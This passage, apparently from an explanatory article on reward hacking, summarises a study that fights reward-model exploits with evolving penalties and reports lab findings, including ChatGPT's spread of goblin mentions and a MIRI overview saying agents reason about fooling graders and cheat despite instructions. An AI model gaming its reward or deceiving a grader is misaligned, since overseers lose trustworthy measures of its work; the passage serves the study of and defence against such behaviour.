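Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, tested retraining on a task close to the earlier example of the stroke. Their reward model was trained on clinical psychologists' preferences between counselling replies. When they trained Qwen3.5-35B against it, the reward kept rising, but scores on a separate counselling benchmark rose and then fell. By the end, about 60% of replies opened with "Okay", up from almost none. In a similar experiment on short stories, nearly every story came to include "galactic", whatever the prompt. A judge that sees one answer at a time can miss this problem because neither word is a fault in a single answer.

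The team then listed the habits that the counselling model had exploited and built about 15,000 pairs of replies to the same prompts, in which the rejected reply had at least one of the habits and the preferred reply had none. They retrained the reward model with these pairs added to the 30,000 original ones. Its accuracy on ordinary test pairs hardly changed (78.5% before, 78.6% after), and a model trained against it still learned to hack the reward, mostly through new exploits.

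This is the most direct evidence that correcting a list of faults leaves others to find, but it comes from a single round of retraining on one task. The pairs were also imperfect. They included no ties, and the preferred replies were ones the original reward model had scored highly, so those replies may have passed on its other faults. Retraining on better pairs, or in several rounds, might do more.

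Baldo and colleagues had more success changing the reward during training. Every five steps, a large language model reads 32 recent answers with their scores and looks for bad habits that the reward model seems to favour. It can add one penalty each time to a list. A smaller judge then checks every new answer against the list:

reward = reward model's score − 0.5 × (number of penalties that apply)

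An answer that scores 2.0 and shows two listed habits therefore earns 1.0. The team drops a penalty when the habit no longer appears. The table shows benchmark scores at their peak and averaged over the last quarter of training.

| Training | Counselling, peak | Counselling, end | Stories, peak | Stories, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model alone | 3.69 | 3.39 | 58.9 | 56.0 |
| With changing penalties | 3.92 | 3.84 | 62.1 | 60.8 |

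The penalties raised the peaks and prevented most of the decline. The model that wrote the counselling penalties also judged the counselling benchmark, which could have favoured the method, but the gain was similar when Kimi K3 judged it instead. The method can only penalise habits that have already appeared in several answers. It also relies on a language model to detect them, so an exploit that also misleads that model could go unpenalised.

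### What laboratories report

Faulty reward signals have affected widely used models. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* traces ChatGPT's habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins to the training of its "Nerdy" personality, where a reward signal favoured metaphors about creatures. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, that personality produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, and a feedback loop in training spread the habit to other modes.

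OpenAI removed the reward signal and filtered creature words from its training data. GPT-5.5 had already begun training by then, and it mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 had, although it never offered the Nerdy personality. Mentions of goblins are easy to notice and count, but a slight increase in unearned confidence could spread in the same way and would be harder to spot.

Anthropic writes in a 2026 assessment of cybersecurity incidents that reward hacking becomes harder to reduce as models advance. It has renewed its efforts to fix or remove training tasks that reward misaligned behaviour. Reward hacking may be harder to reduce partly because newer models can reason about how a grader works. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), an overview by the nonprofit research institute MIRI, reports that agents now reason explicitly about fooling the grader and sometimes cheat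 despite instructions not to. Much of that evidence concerns automated tests that check code by running it, and a judge of prose has no such test.
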